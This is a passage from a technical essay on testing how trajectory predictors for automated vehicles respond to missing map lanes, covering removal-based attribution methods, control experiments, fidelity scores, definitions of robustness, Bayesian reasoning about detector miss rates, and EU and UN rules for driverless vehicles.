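In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in image recognition. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%, so the missing information accounted for only about 13 percentage points of the drop. The other 63 arose because the original network had never learned to handle such images. The MFTP teacher did worse without its map for a similar reason.

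Hooker and colleagues' remedy, remove-and-retrain, trains a new network after each removal, much like a retraining ablation. They acknowledge the drawback that the retrained network is not the one under investigation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the method's scores have a persistent bias related to blurriness.

A small artificial test shows why the two approaches can disagree. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model to 16 inputs, only four of which contained the signal. When they removed the other 12 first, the trained model's accuracy dropped quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative inputs were removed too. The trained model probably did use the 12 inputs, because all 16 contained the same large noise and the model could use any of them to cancel it, although Hooker and colleagues treat the quick drop as misleading. The removal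 test measured how much the trained model relied on those inputs, while retraining measured how much they were needed for accurate predictions.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and ran the altered images through ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. When half of each photograph was missing, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first.

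A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, did much better. Jain and colleagues left patches out of the set instead of painting them black, and the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related one. Training with half the patches missing removed most of the bias in ResNet-50 but made little difference to the transformer.

Motion predictors differ in the same way. A predictor that takes a raster map needs some input in place of a deleted lane, as ResNet-50 did. One that takes lanes as a set of polylines can receive fewer polylines. Lane graphs are harder to classify because a graph without one segment may have a shape that no real road network has, such as a lane that stops in the middle of a junction. *GInX-Eval* (2023), which studies explanations of graph networks, argues that unfamiliar input is an even greater risk for graphs than for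 other data because graphs are discrete. The XHGP recall test seems to have blanked the segments' data and left their links in place, which would be an odd input for a network trained on complete segments.

### An absent lane and an unknown lane

Leaving a lane out of the set cleanly solves only part of the problem, because a map with no right-turn lane normally indicates that cars can't turn right, whereas a missing patch in a photograph shows nothing about what was there. If the forecast drops the right turn after that lane is removed, the predictor may be responding correctly to a different road.

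Covert and colleagues show that, for a given distribution of the data, only one way of removing an input is consistent with the laws of probability. It averages the model's output over everything the missing input might have been, given the inputs that remain. For a single lane:

$$F(x_{\text{rest}})=\sum_{\ell}p(\ell\mid x_{\text{rest}})\,f(x_{\text{rest}},\ell)$$

Here *f* is the predictor's output, *x*_rest is the input without the lane, and *ℓ* ranges over the lanes that could take its place, including no lane.

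Suppose that at the invented intersection, the predictor gives a right turn a probability of 40% when the map includes the true lane. Judging from the rest of the scene, the gap left by deleting that lane could hold a sharp turn like the true one (50% likely), a gentler bend (30%) or nothing (20%). If the predictor gives a right turn probabilities of 40%, 30% and 0% in these three cases, the weighted average is 29%. Not knowing about the lane therefore lowers the probability by 11 percentage points, while deleting the lane lowers it by 40. The other 29 points come from supplying a map on which the turn does not exist.

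The averaging method needs a model of which lanes are plausible, and nobody has an exact one. Still, the choice of what replaces the removed lanes matters. In an experiment on census data, Covert and colleagues compared 30 combinations of removal and scoring methods. Filling gaps with fixed default values gave very different importance scores from methods that used more realistic values.

Averaging can also give credit to a lane that the network ignores. Suppose a network uses lane B but not the parallel lane A. If both are missing and a researcher restores A, the averaging method can use A to estimate where B runs, which improves the forecast. A Shapley value calculated this way would assign some importance to A. Covert and colleagues therefore suggest other removal methods for users who want to know how a model calculates its output.

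### Real maps have gaps too

One defense of lane removal is that vehicles do encounter such gaps. Gogoi and colleagues point out that mapping errors such as a false turn can lead to a confident but wrong forecast. It makes little difference to safety whether a forecast fails because information is missing or because the gap is unfamiliar.

This reply is right about fault testing, but the test then shows only that the predictor fails when a lane goes missing in this way. That result applies to real driving only if the artificial gap resembles a real one. The test also does not show that the predictor, when given the full map, forecast a right turn because of that lane.

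How a developer should fix the failure still depends on its cause. Training with incomplete maps can help if the predictor failed only because its training data lacked such gaps. If the missing lane held information that no other input contains, only a better map or a better detector will restore it.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) measures missingness bias as a shift in a model's predictions as a whole after removals. A similar measurement could check whether a motion predictor reacts to map gaps in general. Researchers could delete random lane segments from thousands of scenes and compare the average forecast speed and the share of turns before and after. If forecasts became slower everywhere, including on empty roads, the lead vehicle would not be needed to explain the slowing scene in the XHGP experiment.

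### Lanes that can replace each other

Suppose two right-turn lanes, A and B, run side by side, and the predictor forecasts a right turn as long as the map contains at least one of them.

| Lanes on the map | Probability of a right turn |
|---|---|
| A and B | 60% |
| A only | 60% |
| B only | 60% |
| Neither | 5% |

Removing lane A or lane B alone doesn't change the probability, but removing both lowers it by 55 percentage points. A researcher who tested one lane at a time would wrongly conclude that the predictor uses neither. Covert and colleagues warn that removing inputs one at a time can give scores near zero to inputs that matter a great deal as a group. The Shapley value, which averages each lane's effect over the combinations, assigns 27.5 points to each lane.

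*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two pedestrians blocking a car's path. Removing one of them would not change the car's behavior.

Removing one lane at a time can also exaggerate reliance on the map. Suppose A and B instead follow one another on a single branch, and the predictor needs both to forecast the turn. Removing either one lowers the probability from 60% to 5%. Adding the two effects gives 110 percentage points, twice the effect of removing both lanes together. The effects of removing single segments therefore can't be added up to measure reliance on a route or on the map.

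XHGP's behaviour looks more like the parallel-lane case. Its forecasts barely changed when one segment was missing and moved to another route when several were. Motion history and traffic can also stand in for a missing lane, since they can show where the road goes. So a forecast that does not change when an entire route is removed may still have used that route when it was available.

Hooker and colleagues recommend removing inputs in stages and looking for a sudden drop, which occurs when the last of several interchangeable inputs is removed. Researchers could test all 16 combinations of lane segments on a four-segment route, but a scene with 60 segments has 1,770 pairs and more than a billion billion combinations. For larger scenes, they have to choose sensible groups to remove, such as all the parallel lanes on a branch, or a branch together with the vehicles driving along it.

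### Deleting lanes that should not matter

A removal test needs a control, as Jain and colleagues showed when they tested explanations of ResNet-50's predictions. They removed the patches that an explanation ranked as most important and counted how often the prediction changed. Removing randomly chosen patches changed it about as often, so the explanation would have looked successful without that comparison.

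The equivalent for lanes is to delete as many irrelevant segments as critical ones. Suppose that deleting three critical segments moves the end of the most probable forecast by 6 metres on average, and deleting three irrelevant ones moves it by 5 metres (invented figures). Most of the effect then has little to do with which lanes are missing. If deleting the irrelevant segments moves it by only 1 metre, the critical lanes clearly matter more. A predictor that samples at random, as XHGP does, also needs a repeat run with nothing deleted, because its forecasts may move by a metre between runs on the same map.

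The irrelevant segments should be similar to the critical ones in number, distance from the car, and whether they are connected or scattered. Using lanes at the edge of the map would make the control too easy. The car should also have no plausible way of reaching the irrelevant lanes, because deleting a route it could have taken but didn't ought to change the forecast probabilities. Even a lane the car can't enter may be relevant if crossing traffic uses it.

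### Removing road users who should not matter

Roelofs and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment with road users instead of lanes. Five people watched each scene from the Waymo validation data and marked every road user whose presence might affect how a human would drive the automated vehicle. The group counted a road user as relevant if any of the five marked it, so that few relevant ones would be missed. On average, 13% of road users met this standard.

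The group then deleted different sets of road users and compared forecasts of the automated vehicle's path. They tested six versions of three predictors: MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer. The table gives the average size of the change in minADE per scene, whether the error rose or fell.

| Deleted road users | Change in minADE (m) |
|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 |
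| Stationary ones | 0.089 |
| Irrelevant ones, as many as the relevant ones | 0.051 |

In the experiment's best-known result, deleting all irrelevant agents changed minADE by 25% to 38% of its original value, depending on the predictor. These figures include both increases and decreases in error, so they don't measure lost accuracy. Average minADE rose by only 2% to 8%, and for MultiPath++ the error fell in 43% of scenes.

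A changed forecast shows that an input influenced it, but not that the network had learned why the input matters. These predictors rely on irrelevant road users in the sense that deleting those road users changes the forecasts. The reliance isn't sensible, because a human driver would have driven the same way without them. After the deletion, some forecasts had the vehicle turning right in the middle of a straight road, and one had it slowing down although the road had become emptier.

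Deleting relevant road users had nearly three times the effect of deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones. Without this control for number, the predictors might seem hardly able to tell the two groups apart, because deleting all the irrelevant road users had almost as much effect as deleting the relevant ones. Distance may explain part of the threefold difference. Relevant road users were 28 metres away on average, compared with 49 metres for road users in general, and forecasts usually changed less when the deleted road users were further away.

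Roelofs and colleagues suggest several causes. The predictors may have learned accidental patterns in the training data, or scenes with few road users may have been rare in training. The predictors may also have inferred the road's edges from parked cars, even though they had a detailed map. The evidence for this last cause is a handful of scenes in which forecasts broke the road rules after the deletion. This explanation fits XHGP's attention to roadside pedestrians and vehicles, and it would mean that traffic can partly substitute for lanes.

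A small change in forecasts after irrelevant road users are deleted does not show that a predictor distinguishes them from relevant ones. On a measure that compared the forecasts with one another, Wayformer's changed least both when irrelevant road users were removed and when relevant ones were. A predictor that took no account of other road users would show no change in either case. Results for the two deletions therefore need to be reported together, as do results for critical and irrelevant lanes.

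To compare forecasts without using the recorded path, Roelofs and colleagues also drew all six trajectories on a grid of half-metre squares, before and after the deletion. They divided the number of squares that both sets crossed by the number that either set crossed. A score of 1 means no visible change and 0 means no overlap. In a lane test, the score would detect a forecast that moved to a different road even if its error stayed the same. But it ignores probabilities and speeds. A straight forecast that shrank from 30 metres to 12 would score about 0.4, and a forecast that partly changed route could score the same.

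Later work has concentrated on road users. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) describes a predictor that estimates which road users influence one another and directs its attention to them. It leaves links between road users and the map to future research. A lane version of the Roelofs experiment would need people to mark the lanes that could affect a driver's choices in each scene.

### Fidelity scores

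Carrasco Limeros and colleagues also used removal to check two explanations of XHGP's forecasts. The first was XHGP's learned attention weights, and the second came from GNNExplainer, a method that searches for the smallest part of a graph that preserves a network's output. Each explanation weighted the links between vehicles, pedestrians and lanes from 0 to 1, and the group treated links weighted at least 0.8 as important.

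They then calculated two fidelity scores:

$$\text{Fidelity}_{+}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\text{without}}\neq\hat y_i\big],\qquad \text{Fidelity}_{-}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\text{only}}\neq\hat y_i\big]$$

Here *ŷ* is the forecast from the full graph of scene *i*. The label "without" marks the forecast after removing the important links, and "only" marks the forecast after keeping only those links. The bracket equals 1 if the forecast changed and 0 if it didn't. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+, because removing the important links changes the forecast, and a low Fidelity−, because those links alone are enough to reproduce it.

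| Explanation | Links rated important | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 19% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Attention weights | 36% | 0.57 | 0.96 |

By these formulas, removing the links GNNExplainer marked as important changed the forecast in 47% of scenes, and keeping only those links changed it in 97%. The selected links were therefore necessary about half the time and almost never sufficient. In the 53% of scenes where removing them didn't change the forecast, either XHGP's forecast didn't depend on the information in those links or the same information was available elsewhere.

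A Fidelity− of 0.97 is close to the worst possible value, but the paper doesn't comment on it. The column may mistakenly report the share of forecasts that stayed the same instead of the share that changed. If so, GNNExplainer's selection was sufficient in 97% of scenes rather than 3%.

The scores would be hard to interpret in either case, because the formulas come from classification, where two labels either match or don't. Two trajectories almost never match exactly, and the paper doesn't specify how close they must be to count as equal. A very strict tolerance would push both scores towards 1, however good the explanation was.

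Unfamiliar input affects Fidelity− most, because keeping only GNNExplainer's selection means deleting 81% of the links. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues that such reduced graphs often differ too much from the training data for the usual scores to be reliable, and proposes replacement scores that are less affected by the difference.

The test also had no random control. Deleting a random 19% of the links might have changed the forecast in 10% of scenes or in 45%, and only the first result would make 0.47 impressive. The higher Fidelity+ of the attention weights also doesn't show that they explain XHGP better, because removing the links they ranked as important meant removing almost twice as many.

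### What each test supports

The table applies these points to the main kinds of test. If the predictor samples at random, each test also needs a repeat run on the unchanged input.

| Test | A changed forecast or error supports | No change supports | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lane deletion | The predictor depends on lanes somewhere in the scene or reacts to gaps | The remaining input is enough at that lane recall | The same deletions on a version trained with gaps |
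| Deletion of critical lanes | Those lanes, or the gap they leave, affect the forecast | Other inputs can replace them, or the predictor never used them | Equally many irrelevant lanes at similar distances; joint removal of lanes that can replace each other |
| Removal of the whole map | The trained network depends on receiving a map | History and traffic are enough in these scenes, or the network neglects the map | A version trained without a map |
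| Replacement of a lane | The lane supplied to the predictor influences the forecast | The predictor ignores the lane, rejects it, or has not yet reached the point where the two lanes differ | A plausible and an implausible lane in the same scene, at several distances |
| Bending the road | The predictor uses the shape of the road | It neglects that shape, at least for this bend | A predictor with no map; a lane follower to confirm that a car could drive the road |
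| Retraining without a map | Map data help this design | Other inputs contain the same information; an existing network may still rely on its map | Several training runs of each version |
| Keeping only the "important" inputs | The selected inputs are not enough, or the reduced input is too unfamiliar | The selected inputs are enough | A random selection of the same size |

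## What robustness to a missing map should mean

A removal test can show that a forecast changed, but judging whether it should have changed requires a definition of robustness. The right definition depends on why the lane is missing, because the reason affects how drivers behave but does not change the map input.

| Why the map has no right-turn lane | What drivers do | Suitable forecast |
|---|---|---|
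| A detector overlooked it | They keep using it | About the same as with the full map |
| It never existed | They take another route | No right turn |
| A road crew closed it | They take another route, often slowing or merging near the closure | No right turn, and slower traffic near the closure |

*Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes changes that make the input less reliable, such as sensor noise, from changes that represent real situations missing from the recordings. Deleting a lane could be either kind of change. Hagenus and colleagues describe a similar problem with motion histories. After a large change to a history, it is hard to tell whether the predictor is fragile or the history now means something else.

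In a masking test, the lane always existed when the future path was recorded. Distance scores such as minADE therefore favour forecasts that treat the missing lane as a detector error, especially when researchers delete the lanes on the recorded path. A predictor that correctly forecasts no turns into closed lanes would do badly in such a test.

### Unchanged forecasts

Applied to maps, the survey's idea of robustness as consistent output becomes:

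$$D\big(f(X,m),\,f(X,m')\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Here *f* is the forecast, *X* is the motion history and traffic, *m* is the full map, and *m′* is the map with the gap. *D* measures the difference between the two forecasts, and *ε* is the largest difference allowed.

This definition works well for a short gap in an otherwise visible lane, or for a lane that does not affect what the car will do. But a predictor that ignores the map also satisfies it. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues tested a constant-velocity baseline, whose error was 8.83 metres with or without road information. Removing that information raised the minADE of MultiPath++ from 1.34 to 2.30 metres. This was still about a quarter of the baseline's error, although MultiPath++ had several attempts per case and the baseline had one.

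Navarro and colleagues apply the same standard to road users, arguing that masking irrelevant ones should not change the forecast. They masked irrelevant road users in the scenes that had the most of them, and the minFDE of four predictors was 21% to 27% higher there than in ordinary scenes. However, the error of a network that received only the car's own history was also 12% higher in those scenes, and masking other road users can't affect that network. Part of the increase must therefore come from the scenes being harder. A test of whether forecasts stay the same should compare the same scenes before and after information is removed.

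### Limited growth in error

Another definition limits the relative increase in error:

$$\frac{E(m')-E(m)}{E(m)}\le\delta$$

*E* is an error such as minADE, and *δ* is the largest increase allowed. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues measured this increase for about 64,000 road users in the Waymo data after removing all road information. They chose this test because they had seen road information become unavailable when running predictors in a real vehicle. They then retrained each predictor on the original data plus a copy without road information.

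| Predictor | Training data | minADE with roads (m) | minADE without roads (m) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCNN | Complete | 1.39 | 2.93 | 111% |
| MotionCNN | Half without roads | 1.35 | 1.59 | 18% |
| MultiPath++ | Complete | 1.34 | 2.30 | 72% |
| MultiPath++ | Half without roads | 1.56 | 1.81 | 16% |

The measure is most useful for comparing predictors that are equally accurate with the full map. Otherwise it can rank them wrongly. The retrained MultiPath++ has the smallest increase in the table, but the retrained MotionCNN has a lower error both with and without roads.

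A limit on how much the error may grow without a map also ignores how often the map fails. Retraining raised MultiPath++'s error by 0.22 metres with road information and lowered it by 0.49 metres without it. If *r* is the share of cases without road information, retraining lowers the average error only when 0.49*r* is greater than 0.22(1 − *r*), or when *r* exceeds 31%. A developer whose maps fail in 1% of cases would therefore get a lower average error from the original version, even though its error grows by a larger percentage when the map is missing.

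### Compliance with the remaining lanes

A third definition requires forecasts to stay on the road shown by the incomplete map. With *A*(*m′*) for the drivable area on that map:

$$P\big(\hat y_t\in A(m')\text{ for every }t\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Requiring forecasts to stay within the mapped drivable area is appropriate when a missing lane never existed, and usually when it is closed. The requirement fails when a detector has overlooked the lane, because it rules out a turn that drivers are still making. It can also fail at roadworks, where cones may guide traffic across a line that the map treats as the edge of the road. Measuring compliance against the true drivable area avoids the problem with overlooked lanes, but the vehicle doesn't have that information while driving.

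### At least as good as a map-free predictor

If a vehicle could run a map-free predictor instead, a predictor with a damaged map should do no worse:

$$E_f(m')\le E_g$$

Here *g* is a good predictor trained without a map. This is a sensible minimum when the whole map is missing, but the result depends on the choice of *g*. MotionCNN's error without roads was 2.93 metres, well below the 5.16 metres of a simple recurrent network and the 8.83 metres of the constant-velocity baseline, though neither baseline received information about other road users. When MotionCNN was trained with roads missing, its error without roads was 1.59 metres, so the original version fails if *g* is the version trained that way.

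Navarro and colleagues use two references. Their quality score compares a predictor with a network that receives neither map nor traffic. Their stability score compares it with the same design trained and tested on ordinary random splits of the data. For one measure of error, both scores have the form:

$$\sqrt{\frac{E_{\text{ref, familiar}}}{E_{\text{familiar}}}\cdot\frac{E_{\text{ref, unfamiliar}}}{E_{\text{unfamiliar}}}}$$

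A score above 1 means the predictor does better than the reference. Averaged over Navarro and colleagues' three benchmarks, the history-only network has the highest stability, at 1.03, and the lowest quality, at 1 by definition. Wayformer has the highest quality, at 2.80, but a stability of 0.95. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference is an open problem. A constant-velocity model is easy to interpret but too weak to be informative, while a trained network is stronger but harder to interpret.

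Liu and colleagues, who proposed Map Information Effectiveness, argue that only models that perform well both with and without maps should count as safe. They don't define "well", but the performance of a map-free predictor could serve as the threshold. That threshold would be too lenient when only a little of the map is missing. If one lane out of 60 is missing, a predictor should use the other 59 and do better than one without a map.

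### Safe behaviour of the planner

Forecasts affect safety through the planner that uses them, so a definition could instead limit the risk of the resulting plan:

$$P\big(\text{collision}\mid\text{plan based on }f(X,m')\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Suppose the automated vehicle is waiting to pull out onto the road straight ahead, just beyond the right turn. It has room to pull out if the focal vehicle turns right, but would cause a collision if the focal vehicle goes straight. A cautious planner that pulls out only when the probability of going straight is below 1% will wait whether the forecast gives the right turn a probability of 20% or 70%. The choice of forecast doesn't affect safety here, although the two might have very different accuracy scores.

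A vehicle that never pulls out can meet this definition's collision limit with any forecast, even a random one, so the test also needs a limit on unnecessary waiting and braking. A safe result applies only to the planner tested, because a more aggressive planner might pull out when given the same forecast.

### Calibrated probabilities

A predictor may also respond to a gap by spreading its probability over more outcomes. Its probabilities are calibrated if, for example, cars turn right in 20% of the cases where it gives a right turn a 20% chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) measures this with expected calibration error, which groups forecasts into bins by probability:

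$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar p_b-o_b\big|$$

Bin *b* contains *n_b* of the *N* forecasts. Their average probability is *p̄_b*, and the outcome occurs in a share *o_b* of them. Lower values are better.

Calibration is most useful when the vehicle can't tell why a lane is missing, because the forecast can give some probability to each explanation. But a predictor that ignores the map and sets every car's probability of turning right to the average frequency of right turns is also calibrated. Negative log-likelihood can reveal this weakness because it is lower for forecasts that correctly distinguish one case from another. For a choice between routes, it is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the route the car took.

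### Averaging over the maps that could be true

How much should the probabilities change when a lane is missing? If *m̃* is the map that the vehicle observes, the best forecast averages over the true maps that could have produced it:

$$p(Y\mid\tilde m,X)=\sum_m p(m\mid\tilde m,X)\,p(Y\mid m,X)$$

The first factor is the probability of each possible true map, given the observed map, the motion history and the traffic. The second is the forecast that would be right if that map were true. The formula assumes that, once the true map, history and traffic are known, the detector's output adds no information about what the driver will do.

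Bayes' rule gives the probability of each map:

$$p(m\mid\tilde m,X)\propto p(\tilde m\mid m,X)\,p(m\mid X)$$

The probability that a candidate map is the true one therefore depends on how plausible it was before the detector's output and how often the detector would produce the observed map if the candidate were true.

Of 1,000 intersections like the invented one, 800 have a right-turn lane open to traffic. The detector misses 10% of lanes and never reports one that isn't there, so it finds 720 and misses 80. It reports no right-turn lane at those 80 intersections or at the 200 that have none. The lane therefore exists in 80 of these 280 cases, a probability of 0.29. If 70% of cars turn right where the lane exists, 56 of the 280 cars turn right, a probability of 0.20.

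The result changes with the detector's miss rate:

| Share of lanes missed | Lane exists although not seen | Right turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.56 |

In the last row, a lorry blocks the view completely, so detecting no lane gives no information about whether one is there. A map should therefore distinguish places where the detector found no lane from places it couldn't observe. Most predictors receive the same gap in both cases.

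The example also shows that a forecast should not always become less certain when a lane is missing. With the lane visible, the right turn has a probability of 0.70. At a 10% miss rate, removing the lane changes the forecast to 0.20 for the turn and 0.80 for other routes, which is more certain than before. At a 50% miss rate, the probabilities are almost even, so the forecast is less certain.

A masking test can penalize the correct forecast. Suppose researchers score only the 80 intersections where the detector missed an existing lane. Since 70% of those cars turn right, the correct forecast of 0.20 has an average negative log-likelihood of 1.19, while an unchanged forecast of 0.70 scores 0.61. Lower is better, so the unchanged forecast looks better. Over all 280 intersections where no lane is visible, the correct forecast scores better, with 0.50 against 1.03.

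A fair test must therefore include places that never had the lane, in realistic proportion to the places where the detector missed it. Random deletion across a whole dataset partly achieves this because the dataset contains both kinds of place, but deleting the recorded path from every scene does not.

Training with randomly deleted lanes can teach a network to approximate this average if the deletions resemble real detector errors. The deletion rate then acts as an assumed miss rate. This may help explain the trade-off between deletion rates that Monninger and colleagues found when they trained a mapping network with gaps.

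### When slowing, switching or staying the same is right

Motion history also provides evidence about the missing lane. Suppose that 90% of cars about to turn right slow down, compared with 20% of all other cars (invented figures). At a 10% miss rate, seeing the focal vehicle slow raises the probability of a right turn from 0.20 to 0.53 and the probability that the lane exists from 0.29 to 0.58. But if a braking lead vehicle would make 90% of cars slow whatever their route, the probability of a right turn stays at 0.20.

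A forecast that slows behind the lead vehicle is right when the traffic requires it. If the focal vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, 15 metres behind a lead vehicle moving at 4 metres per second, the gap will close in 2.5 seconds unless the focal vehicle slows or leaves the lane. The forecast should then include slowing whether or not the map shows the lanes. If both vehicles are moving at a steady 10 metres per second, following requires no sharp braking, so a sharp slowdown after the lanes are removed would need another justification, such as a closure or braking that had already begun. Without the speeds in XHGP's slowing scene, we can't tell whether its response was right.

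Moving every forecast to another route is right if the lane is closed or the detector never misses a lane. At a 10% miss rate, the right turn should keep a probability of 0.20. XHGP's forecast for the right-turn scene comes closer to this in the 2022 account, where one unlikely mode still turned right, than in the 2023 account. But at a 50% miss rate, even the 2022 forecast would give the turn far too little probability.

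Forecasts should stay almost the same when the remaining evidence makes the missing lane nearly certain. If visible lane continues on both sides of a 20-metre gap, the missing segment might have a prior probability of 0.999 of existing. If a detector that misses 10% of segments doesn't find it, that probability would fall only to 0.99. XHGP's small response to single gaps is therefore reasonable on straight roads. A stable forecast is also right when the car is already well into a turn, or when the missing lane doesn't affect the driver's choices.

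### When the probabilities are unknown

Developers don't know how likely each map error is, but every forecast implies an assumption about it. At the invented intersection, leaving the right turn's probability at 0.70 means assuming the gap is certainly a detector error, while lowering it to zero means assuming the gap is certainly real. Estimating how likely each error is makes the assumption explicit, so others can check it.

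Developers can estimate some of the probabilities. They can measure a detector's miss rate by running it on roads with accurate maps, and break the results down by distance, weather and blocked view. Surveys of changed roads, such as Lambert and Hays's, give a starting estimate for outdated maps. For lines that a detector outputs, confidence scores like those of Gogoi and colleagues give a further estimate.

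A range may be enough. With *q* for the miss rate, the right-turn probability in the example is:

$$p(\text{right})=\frac{0.7\times0.8\,q}{0.8\,q+0.2}$$

If the miss rate lies between 5% and 20%, the probability lies between 0.12 and 0.31. The cautious planner waits at every value in that range, so a more precise estimate would not change its decision. If a planner's decision varied within the range, it could choose the action with the least harmful worst case, or wait for a better view.

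The objection remains strong for errors nobody has anticipated. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues argue that developers can't identify every complication on the road and that training on known faults doesn't guarantee robustness to others. Treating detector errors as independent would also give false precision, because real gaps cluster. When the probability of a failure can't be estimated reliably, limiting the vehicle's behaviour is more useful than making a precise forecast.

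### What regulations require

Regulations for automated vehicles take this approach. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It remains in force, as amended by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

Under the 2022 text, a vehicle must respond appropriately to roadworks and road markings. It must also recognize the conditions its maker designed it for, including road and lane markings, and detect when those conditions no longer hold. When it reaches the limits of those conditions, it must stop in the safest possible place and aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

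The 2022 text treats maps as a component that manufacturers must document, but its performance requirements don't mention them. The manufacturer's safety analysis must still cover risks from "lack of or wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment", which could include a wrong map. The regulation also requires vehicles to anticipate the behaviour of other road users, but it sets no accuracy threshold for forecasts.

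This is closest to defining robustness by the planner's behaviour. It also leaves open when a map error puts a vehicle outside its operating conditions. A vehicle that stopped every time a line briefly disappeared from its online map would be unusable, and stopping in a freeway lane can be dangerous.

International rules are moving in the same direction. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Because countries belong to different vehicle agreements, there are two instruments, one of which is a UN Regulation for approving vehicles. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the UN received the draft on July 28 and will consider it adopted unless countries block it within six months.

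The other is a Global Technical Regulation. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft from earlier in the year requires that the system's driving not cause a collision and that the system respond to relevant objects and events. Manufacturers must also describe the road types and conditions in which the system is meant to operate.

According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both drafts rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on monitoring vehicles in service and on a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A lane-removal test could be part of that evidence, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the test's artificial map gaps resemble real ones and that the vehicle behaves safely when the forecast is wrong.

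### What a test report should state

A report on missing lanes should give enough detail for readers to apply their own definition of robustness:

- The meaning of the gap, including whether the predictor can distinguish a place with no detected lane from one that the sensors couldn't observe.
- The exact change to the input, including the number, position and duration of the gaps, and whether the lane's links and drivable area remained.
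- The assumed frequency of each map error, its source, and how the results change over a plausible range.
- The error in metres with complete and incomplete maps, for the most probable forecast as well as the best of *K*, along with the share of scenes in which the forecast became much worse.
- The probability of each plausible route, with calibration and negative log-likelihood calculated separately for scenes with and without a visible lane.
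- The results of a strong predictor trained without maps and of a version trained with gaps, both with the same forecast length and number of attempts.
- The results of deleting irrelevant lanes, and the variation between training runs.
- The planner's collisions, hard braking and unnecessary stops, if the report makes a claim about safety.

A report could then make a specific claim instead of calling a predictor "robust to missing lanes". Here is an example with invented figures: "When a detector missed 10% of lanes, the predictor gave right turns an average probability of 21% at intersections with no visible right-turn lane, and 20% of cars there turned right. Its minADE at these intersections was 1.4 metres, compared with 1.6 metres for a predictor trained without maps."
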